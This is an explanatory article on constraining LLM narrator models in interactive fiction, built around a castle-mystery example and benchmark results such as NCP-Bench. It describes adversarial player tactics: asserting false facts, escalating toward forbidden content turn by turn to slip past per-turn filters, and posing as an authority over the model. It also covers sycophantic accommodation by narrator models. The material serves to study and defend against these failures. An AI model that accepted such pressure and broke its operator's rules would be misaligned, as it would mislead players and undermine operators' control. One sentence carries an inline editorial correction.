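# Keeping AI-generated interactive stories within their setting and ethical limits when players push against them

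## What must a generated story obey, and how do players push against it?

An interactive narrative is a story that unfolds turn by turn in response to what a player does or types. Older text adventures accept a fixed set of commands, such as taking an object or walking into a room. In a newer kind of game, the player can type anything, and a large language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue the text it receives) writes what happens next. A model used this way is a narrator model. Its role is similar to that of the game master in a tabletop role-playing game, who describes the world, speaks for every character except the players' own, and rules on what the players attempt.

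Operators of AI-generated interactive stories want the text to fit the story world and stay within certain ethical limits. *Emerging Practices in LLM-integrated Game Writing* (Sezen and Sezen, 2025) points out that game writers have always had to weigh the player's freedom against the author's control. Free text input makes that harder because no author can foresee every sentence a player might type.

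### How a language model runs a story

With the authoring tool in *Elsewise* (2026), an author describes the world and its characters and writes a list of rules in ordinary language, each pairing a condition with an effect. The model and the player then take turns, and at the end of each round the system checks which conditions the story has met.

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a single turn in symbols. At turn *t*, the narrator model receives the history *H*<sub>t</sub> and the player's text *u*<sub>t</sub>, and returns the next passage, *y*<sub>t</sub>. Both *u*<sub>t</sub> and *y*<sub>t</sub> then join the history for the next turn. A plain narrator model has no other record of the story world, so each turn it has to work out from the history who is where and who holds what. A false statement in the history therefore looks much like a true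 one on the next turn.

The story's history can also outgrow the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. *CriticaLLM* (2026), which describes an automated game master for tabletop games, notes that the text of an adventure is often too long to fit. Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*, a help page for the text adventure AI Dungeon, explains how the company chooses what to drop. The system first adds the material it counts as required, up to 70% of the window. It always includes the player's latest line in full. The author's note, the plot essentials, the instructions and the story summary follow in that order of priority, and the system shortens or omits whatever exceeds the limit, cutting from the end. It adds background entries called story cards only if recent turns contain their trigger words. In a crowded session, the model is therefore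 more certain to receive the player's latest line than the rules.

### A castle with three rules

Take an invented game: a castle mystery set in the 1300s, for players aged 13 and over. It has three rules.

- The only key lies locked in the tower.
- Nothing electrical exists.
- No child comes to physical harm.

Some way into the story, the player writes that they took the key yesterday. (Ma and colleagues use a very similar claim as their own example.)

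The rules about the key and about electricity are setting constraints, which define what is true or possible in the story world, including its facts, period, plot order and characters. Electricity must stay absent throughout the story, but the key can move once somebody has got into the tower and carried it out. Ma and colleagues use the word "commitment" for a plot rule that the story has to keep, which may be a condition that must stay true, an order of events, or a goal the player must reach. The ban on electricity is a commitment in this sense, but the key's location is not, because play is allowed to change it.

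The rule about children is an ethical constraint, meaning a rule about what the story may depict or help with, whatever the setting allows. A child could be injured in the fourteenth century, but the operator has excluded this because of who plays the game and what the operator is prepared to publish.

Some ethical constraints are much stricter than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, bans sexual content involving minors outright, "whether fictional or real". It also bans detailed, actionable steps for harmful activities, with no exception for historical or informational purposes. It permits gore and erotica in suitable contexts. The ban on instructions matters to fiction because readers could use a working method outside the story. A character may poison the wine, but the passage may not teach the reader how to do it.

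### When a faithful villain does wrong

Ethical limits can conflict with the demands of the setting. For teenage users, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". In a castle mystery, one of those goals is a convincing culprit. A guilty steward who confesses at the first question, or who turns out to be kind, ruins the plot. The setting may even require a character to be villainous. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to an assigned role, includes an antagonist whose specification demands a threatening, contemptuous or coldly amused tone and counts genuine warmth towards the players as a breach.

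Models play villains less faithfully than heroes. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of that year play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, while other models deducted points for each lapse from the character's traits. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed but good characters (3.14) and egoists (2.71), so selfishness seems to cause more difficulty than outright malice, which adds little. Yi and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training. That is plausible, since the worst-played traits were deceit and manipulation, but they compared finished models and did not test the explanation by varying the training.

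A clear line between depicting a wrong and endorsing it would relieve the conflict, but philosophers of games have argued over where that line runs. Sebastian Ostritsch holds that playing a violent game is not intrinsically immoral, and that a game becomes immoral when, taken as a whole, it endorses an immoral view of the real world. Young (2017), in *Objections to Ostritsch's argument*, replies that people can rationally disagree about whether the same content glorifies murder. Ostritsch's test seems fair for a finished game, since readers can weigh the whole work.

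*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Ostritsch's test is a fair one for readers of a finished game, since they can weigh the whole work.")*

A narrator model writes one passage at a time, so nobody can yet judge whether the whole story endorses what it depicts. The castle's third rule avoids this question by forbidding physical harm to a child, whatever the story's attitude to it. This makes the rule easier to check, but it also excludes some serious scenes that don't endorse the harm.

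### How players push

An adversarial player tries to make the system break a constraint, either from inside the story or by addressing the model behind it. In the claim about the key, the player works from inside the story by stating a falsehood as settled fact. Ma and colleagues report that many models accept such claims, either rewriting past events to fit or allowing an impossible jump, in plausible-sounding prose.

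Players can also steer the plot toward forbidden content a little each turn, so that no single turn looks like a violation. A check that examines only one turn at a time can pass every turn and miss this gradual shift, while the growing history makes each new step look like a natural continuation.

Other players drop the fiction and address the model directly, disputing its rules or posing as someone with authority over the game. The model receives both the operator's instructions and the player's messages as text, so it needs a way to tell which has authority. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in marked blocks, which have no authority by default. The *RoleFUZZER* antagonist must also never mention prompts or safety rules. A narrator model that leaves the story to cite a safety rule may therefore break a setting constraint while keeping an ethical one.

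Much rule-breaking is innocent. Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues (2025) observe in *STORY2GAME* that a player who does not know the story will want to do things its author never planned. In the castle, a player may write out of habit that they switch on the light. Others break the rules out of curiosity. Sezen and Sezen cite reviewers of a detective demo who enjoyed finding responses that broke the narrative.

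A player's wording alone rarely reveals the motive. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests claims of expertise, plausible but irrelevant reasoning and the omission of risks, all of which it treats as things players naturally say at the table. A sound reply should therefore work whatever the player's motive. Ma and colleagues' rules allow the narrator model to block or redirect an action, but require it to acknowledge the action and explain the outcome. For example, the player in the castle might reach for the key and find an empty pocket.

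### Where a rule can act

An operator can place a rule at six points in the system.

| Place | What it does in the castle |
|---|---|
| Authored actions | An experience manager, the part of the system that accepts, replaces or blocks a player's action, lets the player take the key only inside the tower. |
| Instructions | The text sent to the narrator model states where the key is. |
| Model weights | Fine-tuning, further training on chosen examples or rewards, teaches the model to resist false claims. |
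| Word choice | Constrained decoding restricts or reweights the words the model may choose while it writes. |
| Filter | A separate classifier reads the player's input or the model's output and blocks what it scores as a violation. |
| Program that keeps state | A fact ledger, an explicit list of what is currently true, records the key's location each turn. |

The places suit different rules. Constrained decoding could keep the word "electric" out of the story, but it helps little with the key, because a false sentence about a key uses only ordinary words. Fine-tuning has the more ambitious aim of teaching a model to apply the constraint to new cases, under pressure, without a reminder or an outside check.

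Researchers have mostly relied on instructions. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters and simulated agents run by language models. Thirty-seven used instructions to hold the model to a role, 12 used fine-tuning, two used constrained decoding and one used a moderation filter. Twenty-nine supplied the model with facts about the world, but most systems only put such facts in the prompt, where nothing makes the model's output consistent with them. Mian and colleagues say that instructions need few resources but are vulnerable to adversarial input. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes PANGeA, which adds a check outside the narrator model by using a language-model validator to keep the player's free text within the designer's rules.

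### Average play, worst play and the two errors of a filter

Average-case performance is how often a system follows its rules in ordinary play, and worst-case performance is how often it follows them against the most damaging play anyone can devise. A game can do well on the first and badly on the second because an adversarial player searches for the rare inputs that make the system break its rules, and can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a player who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

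Ma and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, through 100 stories with a simulated adversarial player and again with a cooperative one. Five of the adversarial runs stayed free of conflict, compared with 19 of the cooperative runs, so most stories broke even when the player cooperated. Violations of plot commitments occurred in 26% of adversarial runs and 9% of cooperative ones. Contradictions of fact occurred in 60% and 56%, but the cooperative sessions lasted about twice as long, so their rate of contradictions per turn was roughly half. The adversarial runs don't measure the worst case, because the simulated player used a single strategy and never addressed the model behind the story.

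A filter should be measured separately, by two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of real violations it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable passages it blocks. Suppose a child is harmed in 10 of 1,000 castle passages. A filter with a false negative rate of 10% catches nine of these and misses one. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also blocks about 20 of the 990 acceptable passages, so roughly two-thirds of the passages it blocks are harmless. A stricter threshold would catch more violations but also block more harmless scenes, including those with the frightened page boy who saw the murder, which the mystery may need.

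## What can authored rules and templates guarantee, and where do they stop?

Before language models could write a story's prose, people wrote all of it in advance and a program chose which piece to show next. With this approach, an operator can read every line before a player does. An operator can't do that with a narrator model, so this section examines what the older methods guarantee and their drawbacks.

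### Templates and story grammars

A template is a sentence with gaps. Suppose the castle story's author writes "[Suspect] was in the [room] when the bell rang" and lists four suspects and five rooms. The program can print 20 versions of the line, and the author can check them all.

*Façade*, an interactive drama from 2005, has few gaps to fill in its written dialogue. The player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is collapsing, and can type anything to them. *Writing Façade* (Mateas and Stern, 2008) lists many of the couple's lines. Some have a gap for the player's name or for "he" or "she", and the rest of the wording is fixed.

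A template guarantees approved text only if every gap is filled from a list that the author wrote. If a game prints a name that the player typed, nobody on the staff has approved that part of the text.

A story grammar applies the same idea to the plot. It states which parts a story consists of, and which smaller parts can make up each of those. A grammar for the castle might have three rules:

- A mystery is a crime, then an investigation, then an accusation.
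- An investigation is one clue, or one clue followed by a further investigation.
- A clue is the letter in the chapel or the stain on the steward's sleeve.

The program keeps replacing each part with one of its permitted expansions until only finished passages remain. The grammar guarantees that every story has at least one clue before the accusation. But it doesn't track facts, so the player could find the same letter twice, or examine the steward's sleeve after he has fled the castle.

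### Facts, actions and the tower key

Planning-based systems do track facts. Clerc, Sallak and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative*, set out a typical version. They write each fact as three terms, such as (wolf, inRoom, forest), and the state of the world is the set of facts that are true at that moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it. It also has effects, which are the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. The update rule is:

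new state = old state − deleted facts + added facts

In set notation, *w*<sub>i+1</sub> = (*w*<sub>i</sub> \ *Del*) ∪ *Add*. The table shows the rule applied to the castle. The player starts in the courtyard, and the tower has a window a person can climb through.

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (opening) | | | | (key, in, tower), (player, in, courtyard) |
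| Climb in at the window | (player, in, courtyard) | (player, in, courtyard) | (player, in, tower) | (key, in, tower), (player, in, tower) |
| Take the key | (key, in, tower), (player, in, tower) | (key, in, tower) | (player, has, key) | (player, in, tower), (player, has, key) |

If a player standing in the courtyard writes that they took the key yesterday, a planning system doesn't add the claim to its record of facts, so the key stays in the tower. Only an action can change that record, and "take the key" isn't available in the courtyard. With a plain narrator model, the claim would become part of the model's history.

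Authored rules can guarantee the ban on electricity. If the opening state contains nothing electrical and no action adds anything electrical, nothing electrical can ever appear, however long the game lasts and whatever the player types. The author has to check each action only once, and that covers every possible session, which no number of test sessions could do.

The guarantee depends on the author writing the actions correctly. If the author forgets to make taking the key delete (key, in, tower), the program will record the key as both in the tower and in the player's hand, and will keep running with both facts.

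### When the player breaks the plan

These systems also use the facts to build a plot. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions from the opening state to an ending the author has chosen, with every action's preconditions met. Suppose the castle's plan ends with the steward stealing the key and unlocking the treasury, where the player catches him. If the player drops the key down the well first, the steward can no longer unlock the treasury and the plan fails.

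Young and Riedl's 2003 paper *Towards an Architecture for Intelligent Control of Narrative in Interactive Virtual Worlds* describes how their system, Mimesis, dealt with such moves. Mimesis ran on Unreal Tournament, a commercial 3D game. Before the game carried out each of the player's commands, a component called the mediator checked whether the result would undo a fact that the rest of the plan needed. If it would, Mimesis could respond in two ways.

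One was intervention, which makes the player's action fail. In Young and Riedl's example, the player tries to turn a nuclear reactor's control dial to a dangerous setting, and the dial jams for a moment. In the castle, the key might catch on the rim of the well.

The other was accommodation, which lets the action stand and replans the rest of the story around it. The key is now at the bottom of the well and the setting allows no second one, so the steward has to break down the treasury door, and the noise brings the player running.

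Researchers call the handling of such moves mediation, a technique associated with *Managing interaction between users and agents in a multi-agent storytelling environment* (Riedl, Saretto and Young, 2003). A new plan should fit what the characters already know, since a steward who watched the key fall would not search his pockets for it. *Modelling Character Knowledge in Plan-Based Interactive Narrative to Extend Accomodative Mediation* (Robertson and Young) later added a model of character knowledge to accommodation.

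Replanning can take a great deal of computation, for example when the player stumbles on the solution to a mystery early or destroys something that the ending needs. Blocking an action can spoil the player's sense that their choices matter. Young and Riedl had the planner look for possible clashes before play began and weigh the two drawbacks against each other.

Blocking is harder to disguise when a player persists. The key can catch on the rim of the well once without arousing suspicion, but by the fifth attempt the player will have guessed that the game is protecting it. The operator can tolerate this failure because the player has discovered the constraint without breaking it.

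### One story under three experience managers

Researchers call the conflict between the player's freedom and the author's control the narrative paradox. Players want to act freely and influence the story, while the experience manager has to keep the plot coherent and bring it to an end. Clerc and colleagues tried to measure this conflict by running one story under three experience managers.

The story is based on Little Red Riding Hood, with the player as the hunter, and is complete when the grandmother has the cake. Before then, the author wants one key scene to occur, in which the hunter kills the wolf while the girl or her grandmother is still in its belly. If the player kills the wolf too early, the story skips that scene.

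No people took part. The language model gpt-5-mini played the hunter, reading the latest piece of story text and then proposing an action or doing nothing. Clerc and colleagues did not tell it to be hostile. They ran 100 simulations with each manager:

- **Generative.** This manager looks for an authored action that matches the proposal. If it finds none, it uses gpt-5-mini to create a new action, complete with preconditions and effects, and adds it to the game.
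- **Scripted.** This manager accepts only actions that the author wrote. When a proposal matches none of them, it chooses another step itself, generally an event, which is a step that only the manager can trigger.
- **Scripted with a check.** This manager also works out the state that a proposed action would lead to. If the story would get stuck there, it blocks the action and chooses a different step.

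| Measure | Generative | Scripted | Scripted with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 49% | 11% | 19% |
| Steps that were the manager's own events | 33% | 48% | 83% |
| Stories that included the key scene | 42% | 61% | all, by construction |
| Stories completed | 41% | 88% | all, by construction |

The generative manager failed to complete 59% of its stories, even though the simulated player had not been told to wreck them. Clerc and colleagues say the manager's openness may lead the story away from what the author wrote. The scripted manager completed more than twice as many stories but rejected almost nine in ten proposals.

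A story could also reach its ending without going as the author wished. The scripted manager completed 88% of its stories, but only 61% included the key scene, so at least 27% were completed without it. An author who needs a particular scene has to make it a separate commitment.

The checking manager gets perfect scores by design, because it forces the story through the key scene and blocks any step toward a dead end. Clerc and colleagues therefore left both scores out of their results. It accepted 19% of proposals, compared with 11% for the scripted manager, and they don't explain the difference. The checking manager's own events made up 83% of the steps, which left the player little to decide.

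The scripted manager decided more than its share of events suggests. Events made up 48% of its steps, and the other 52% were actions of the kind a player can take. But the player could propose at most one action per step, and the manager accepted only 11% of proposals. Under Clerc and colleagues' definitions, this means that in at least 41% of steps the hunter did something the player had not proposed.

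The study gives little evidence of how the game would feel to a person. An acceptance rate counts permitted actions, and a player may care more about a few choices that change the story than about many that don't. Clerc and colleagues also cite research on sessions led by human game masters, in which players' sense of agency tended to rise along with narrative structure. The conflict may therefore be milder in practice than these figures suggest.

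Hostile players would probably do more damage under the generative manager. The third manager's check would work against them, because it depends on where an action leads, not on why the player wants it. But a designer who copies the check should extend it more than one step ahead. A player in the tower who kicks away the only ladder can still search the room, so the story isn't stuck yet, but it may be permanently stuck after the search.

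### The cost of writing everything in advance

Both scripted managers depend on the author foreseeing what players will want to do. *Design Techniques for LLM-Powered Interactive Storytelling* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the medium's traditional difficulty, since authors had to anticipate how each of many possible choices would affect the story.

Riedl, Thue and Bulitko (2011) point out in *Game AI as Storytelling* that the amount of authored content in a branching story at least doubles at every branching point, although each player sees only one branch. Suppose every scene in the castle ends with a choice between two options, and the branches never rejoin. After ten choices, the story has 1,024 endings and 2,047 scenes in all, but a player reads only 11 of them in one playthrough. With three options at each choice, the author would have to write 88,573 scenes.

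Authors can save work by letting branches rejoin, but a scene that follows several paths can't include much about what happened on any one of them. Planning is a better way to save work because the author writes only the actions that lead from one state to another, and ten true-or-false facts can describe up to 1,024 states. The drawback is that nobody has read the story in all of those states.

*Façade* instead uses many small pieces that a program can put in almost any order. Mateas and Stern (2005) report in *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* that they wrote about 2,500 short exchanges of one to five lines of dialogue, most of them within 27 larger units called beats. A program selects the next beat by checking each beat's preconditions and how well it suits the drama's rising tension.

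Mateas and Stern made most of the pieces independent so that they wouldn't contradict one another. Grace and Trip can argue about a holiday in Italy before or after they argue about redecorating, because neither quarrel relies on the other. Thousands of orders are possible, but Mateas and Stern admit that few differ in a way that matters. The writing alone took about three person-years, for a drama that lasts about 20 minutes and shows at most a quarter of its content in one session.

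### When the player types something unforeseen

A menu of choices prevents unforeseen input. In *Games and Natural Language Understanding*, Mateas (2004) observed that commercial designers of the time preferred menus because they remembered how often text adventures had failed to understand what players typed.

*Façade* uses hundreds of hand-written rules to sort whatever the player types into about 30 kinds of speech act, such as praise, criticism or flirtation, and the couple react to the kind of act. In informal evaluations, Mateas and Stern found that the program failed to understand the player about 30% of the time. They estimated that the couple gave an immediate, specific and meaningful reaction about a quarter of the time, and little or no reaction about a tenth of the time. The remaining reactions were more generic, slower or shallower.

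Sorting input this coarsely loses much of what players mean. If the castle story did this, asking whether the steward loved the cook and asking whether he poisoned her might both count as "question about the steward" and get the same answer.

Mateas and Stern planned for these failures by writing generic lines with which Grace and Trip deflect confusing or inappropriate input and return to their quarrel. They also made both characters self-absorbed, so that ignoring a remark seems natural. A player whose ordinary remark the program misinterprets can get much the same reply as a player who is trying to shock the characters.

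The sorting also protects the operator, because a hostile message cannot make Grace say anything that wasn't written in advance. At worst it triggers an authored reaction at the wrong moment, and the operator can read every such reaction before release. A language model could also do the sorting, as gpt-5-mini did for the scripted managers in the Red Riding Hood study. If it misclassified the player's input, it could pick the wrong authored action but couldn't add a new one.

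That protection weakens once the system can create new actions. Zhou and colleagues' game uses a language model to write missing actions during play. A player might, for example, decide to break a bucket that the author meant only for carrying water. The system then has to record that buckets can be broken, and may also have to revise the existing action for filling one. Zhou and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the story can still be finished.

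### Rules about meaning

The same scheme can only partly enforce the castle's rule about children. The author could define a fact, (child, is, hurt), and make sure that no action adds it. This stops every harm that the author has labelled as harm, but not harm that follows from events the author never connected to that fact.

Suppose one authored action lets the page boy hide in the hayloft, and another lets the steward burn the hayloft to destroy evidence. Neither passage describes harm to a child. If the player takes the actions in that order, any reader will conclude that the boy has burned, but the program's list of facts will include only that the hayloft is gone.

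A list of forbidden words would not help. One that banned "hurt" and "blood" would block "The boy was not hurt" but allow "The boy never came down from the loft." The harm comes from what the sentences mean together, and a writer can convey it in ordinary words that no list could reasonably ban.

Some ethical constraints concern aspects of the prose that the system's recorded facts don't capture. In a planning system, poisoning the wine deletes and adds the same facts whether the prose describes it in one vague sentence or gives a method that a reader could copy. The facts may also show that the steward killed the cook, but not whether the narration presents the killing as admirable. If a language model writes the prose, a rule engine that checks only the facts will miss both problems.

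In a fully authored game, the writer settles such questions while writing each passage, so the program never has to judge meaning. The great strength of this closed system is that it cannot print a sentence nobody wrote, however hard a player pushes. An operator with a short story and a strict ethical limit may reasonably decide that this safety is worth the labour and the smaller choice of actions.

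The remaining risk is that acceptable passages combine badly. Mateas and Stern carefully matched the tone of *Façade*'s pieces, and found that players often saw causal links between pieces that had none. This made the domestic drama seem richer, but in the castle story it would lead readers to connect the boy with the fire. The author can prevent this by letting the hayloft burn only when it is empty, but only if someone notices that the two passages can occur in the same story.

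## Is it enough to tell the model the rules?

The easiest way to control a narrator model is to write the rules in plain language and send them with every turn. The author then no longer has to foresee each action, which is the main burden of authored systems. If an operator writes that no child comes to physical harm, the model can usually work out that burning a hayloft with a boy inside would break the rule. But the model can still write the forbidden passage, because nothing blocks it the way false preconditions block an action in a planning system.

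### Why an instruction is weaker than a precondition

A narrator model receives the operator's rules, the story so far and the player's latest line as one long sequence of text, and uses all of it to predict the next words. It does not compare an action with recorded facts before it writes. The rules and the player's line both make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

Marking which text comes from the operator helps, because developers train models to give that text more weight. But this is only a learned tendency, and other text can outweigh it.

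Ma and colleagues use the word accommodation for models' readiness to accept false claims like the one about the key, and say it comes from putting apparent helpfulness ahead of consistency. *CriticaLLM* uses the broader term sycophancy, meaning a preference for agreeing with the user over keeping to the truth or established rules.

Accommodation is hard to remove from interactive fiction because it is usually the right response. If a player in the castle takes a grandfather's ring out of a pocket, the player has just invented the ring, and a good game master accepts it. Taking the tower key out of the same pocket looks like the same kind of move, so the model has to distinguish the two by checking them against the story, which has already established where the key is but has never mentioned a ring.

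*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatRPG, a single-player game whose first version relied on instructions alone. Citing a survey by Gallotta and colleagues, the paper lists over-compliance among the known faults of language models as game masters. A game master that agrees to everything can take the game so far from the intended story that it never returns to the plot.

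Players may not object to this. Jørgensen and colleagues report that the eight people who tried the first version of ChatRPG in a pilot study were satisfied and willing to play again. Twelve people later compared it with a second version, which added a separate component to keep records, and preferred the second. Both studies focused on the players' experience, and a player who gets the key just by claiming to have it may still enjoy the game. Ma and colleagues point out that two narrators can write equally appealing stories but differ greatly in how well they keep to the facts. Measuring that difference requires a test that checks each passage against the rules.

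### One hundred films and a difficult player

Ma and colleagues built such a test, NCP-Bench (NCP is short for "narrative commitment preservation"). They built 100 story worlds from the synopses of films in 18 genres, and the player takes the role of one character in each. Every world has a fact ledger, a set of commitments and an ordered list of plot steps. The average world has about 17 opening facts, 12 commitments and 15 plot steps. Three experts later reviewed all 100 worlds and between them flagged seven for local ambiguities.

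In the castle, the three types of commitment might look like this:

- Invariant: the steward does not learn that the player suspects him until the accusation.
- Ordering: the player has to find a clue before accusing anyone.
- Achievement: the player exposes the steward.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as the adversarial player. It receives only the story text, never the ledger or the commitments, and writes one short first-person move per turn. It is instructed to behave like a suspicious, impatient or mischievous player. It may accuse someone too early, rush the plot or bring in objects from the wrong century, but it may not ask about hidden rules or address the system behind the story.

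The narrator model replies in at most 150 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now acting as an automatic auditor, then looks for three kinds of conflict:

- The passage contradicts the ledger (a fact conflict).
- It breaks a commitment (a commitment conflict).
- It ignores what the player tried to do (a player-input conflict).

If the auditor finds a conflict, it checks again, and a confirmed conflict ends the run. Otherwise, it adds any new facts to the ledger, removes those that are no longer true, and lets play continue for up to 100 turns. A run succeeds if the story reaches all its achievements before a confirmed conflict or the turn limit ends it.

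Ma and colleagues use the opening of *Iron Man* to illustrate a conflict. The player, as Tony Stark, announces that he is flying away in his armour. According to the ledger, he has not started building it, and the commitments require his capture and forced labour to come first. Describing the flight would therefore contradict a fact and break an ordering commitment. The narrator could avoid both by having Stark reach for a suit that isn't there.

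The study's appendix confirms that the narrator model is told the rules. Every turn, it receives the current facts, the commitments, the current plot step, its own earlier passages and the player's move. Its instructions are to put advancing the plot above obeying the player, to answer impossible moves with obstacles inside the story, and to accept facts the player has made up only if events in the story support them. Instructions therefore have a better chance of working here than in many games, which would not send the model such a complete and current list.

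### How long six models lasted

The table gives the results for six narrator models. One run can end with more than one kind of conflict, so the three conflict columns can add up to more than 100%.

| Narrator model | Average turns | Fact conflict | Commitment conflict | Player-input conflict | Plot completed | Commitments met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.92 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 9.94% | 11.22% |
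| GPT-4o-mini | 24.80 | 64% | 32% | 11% | 10.57% | 10.90% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.76 | 68% | 33% | 26% | 13.16% | 10.60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.88 | 55% | 32% | 23% | 15.40% | 13.42% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.87 | 65% | 47% | 12% | 12.07% | 10.37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.88 | 66% | 54% | 11% | 10.26% | 5.18% |

GPT-5.2 did best, with 42% of its stories still free of conflict after 20 turns. (The conference abstract by Ma and colleagues gives 40%, which the full paper has since replaced.) If the chance of failure, *p*, is the same on every turn, then:

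(1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.42, so *p* = 1 − 0.42<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.042

That is a failure rate of about 4.2% per turn, or one bad passage in 24. An operator who read a few sample passages could easily find nothing wrong. At the same rate, only 1.3% of stories would last 100 turns. For 90% of stories to last that long, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.1% per turn, roughly a fortieth of GPT-5.2's.

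The rate was probably not constant. A steady 4.2% per turn would give an average run of about 23 turns, but GPT-5.2 averaged almost 33. Some stories seem to have broken early while others lasted a long time, so 4.2% is a rough average over easy and difficult worlds.

Fact conflicts ended between 40% and 68% of runs, depending on the model. These percentages understate the differences between models, because some runs were much shorter than others. GPT-5.2 had about 1.2 fact conflicts per 100 turns, compared with 2.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for Kimi-K2.5. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, lasted longer than four of the other five models, so an operator can't assume that a newer or larger model will follow the rules better.

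A long run is also not necessarily a good story, because a narrator can avoid contradictions by letting very little happen. GPT-5.2's runs covered about 10% of the plot on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2's covered 15% in half as many turns. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns and reached one of the 13 plot steps. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached the 100-turn limit without a conflict, and most of those still had unmet commitments.

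Ma and colleagues also had a human author narrate *Iron Man* against the adversarial player. The author completed all 13 plot steps in 19 turns, with no conflicts and every achievement reached. In another session, the author tried to last as long as possible and covered five steps in 100 turns. The task is therefore possible, at least for one person and one film.

### How far to trust the figures

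A language model did the auditing, so its mistakes affect the results. Human experts reviewed the final results of 100 GPT-4o-mini runs and disputed four, all borderline fact conflicts. That suggests few false alarms, but it gives less evidence about contradictions the auditor missed in earlier turns. The auditor also updates the ledger, so if it records a fact wrongly, a consistent passage could later look like a contradiction.

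Ma and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini runs with two other models as auditors. Depending on the auditor, 60% to 67% of runs had fact conflicts and 26% to 41% had commitment conflicts. GPT-5.2, the strictest auditor, passed no runs, and the other two passed five each. The percentages are therefore approximate, especially for commitments, but all three auditors failed most of the stories.

The test is stricter than most players would be, because one contradiction ends the run. For example, in an *Indiana Jones* story, the narrator described an inflated raft as deflated without explaining what had happened. A player might not notice or care, so the 42% figure is not an estimate of how many games would feel broken.

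Using famous films may have made the task harder. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the narrator used the hero's well-known complaint about snakes long before the plot step that reveals his fear. In *Toy Story*, it mentioned that Buzz Lightyear was absent, though the player's character had never heard of him. Models were probably trained on a lot of text about these films, which would not be true of an original story. Sending the rules can also cause this kind of leak, because an instruction to keep a name secret has to include the name.

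The adversarial player applies pressure on every turn, which few real players would do, but it never argues with the model directly, as some of them do. The test covers only setting constraints, so a model that does well on it could still often break ethical ones. None of the six narrators was among the leading models of late 2026, and newer models may fail much less often.

### How much of the failure comes from the player?

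The earlier comparison of adversarial and cooperative play with GPT-4o-mini can help separate accommodation from other causes. Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with an added memory system. The table shows the share of runs that ended in each kind of conflict, with the number per 100 turns in brackets. GPT-5.4-mini was the auditor in all three cases, so the figures for adversarial play differ slightly from those above.

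| | Adversarial player | Cooperative player | Adversarial player, with memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.16 | 46.08 | 30.05 |
| Fact conflict | 60% (2.7) | 56% (1.2) | 59% (2.0) |
| Commitment conflict | 26% (1.2) | 9% (0.2) | 4% (0.1) |
| Player-input conflict | 13% (0.6) | 18% (0.4) | 38% (1.3) |

The adversarial player more than doubled the number of fact conflicts per turn and increased commitment conflicts per turn about sixfold. Plot rules seem especially vulnerable to pressure, probably because a cooperative player rarely tries to do things in the wrong order.

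Player-input conflicts ended a larger share of the cooperative runs. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because cooperative players give the narrator more moves to acknowledge. But the rate of these conflicts per turn was lower, so the greater length of the cooperative runs is enough to explain the increase.

The model contradicted itself even when the player cooperated, which accommodation can't explain. Ma and colleagues also blame the model's lack of an explicit record of the story world and its training, which rewards predicting the next word and does not directly penalise a contradiction that reads well.

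A missing record seems a weaker explanation for this test, because the model narrating the story received an up-to-date ledger every turn. In one *Alien* story, the ledger placed Captain Dallas on the bridge, but the model put him in a doorway, wrote that he was not on the bridge, and never explained how he had moved.

Some narrators failed in the opposite way, by overriding the player's actions to protect the plot. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, and the narrator wrote that the player had deleted it unsent. In *Casino Royale*, the player pointed out two suspects to security, and the narrator made both of them vanish. GPT-5.2 had the fewest fact conflicts, but it ignored the player about twice as often per turn as GPT-4o-mini did. If an operator gives firmer instructions to a narrator that complies too much, it could start overruling the player too readily.

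### Better memory and longer instructions

The memory system in the table is HiAgent, which condenses earlier parts of a long task into summaries so the model can keep track of its goals. It cut commitment conflicts from 26% of runs to 4%, probably because summaries keep the main events and their order, which ordering commitments depend on.

The same system raised player-input conflicts from 13% of runs to 38%. Ma and colleagues think the summaries turned specific actions into general descriptions and left out what the player was trying to do. In the castle, a player might search the tower to plant a false letter for the steward to find. If the summary records only that the player searched the tower, the narrator may miss why the player then sends the steward upstairs.

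Part of the increase comes from how the test counts failures. A run that no longer ends in a commitment conflict continues and may later end in another kind of conflict. But player-input conflicts per turn also doubled, so the memory system seems to have made the narrator less responsive. Ma and colleagues did not test their explanation by changing how the summaries are written.

The memory system barely changed the share of runs with a fact conflict. None of its runs reached every achievement, while two of the plain model's runs did. It might still be worth using for an operator who cares most about the order of the plot, but it would not suit a game whose main attraction is that the story responds to what players do.

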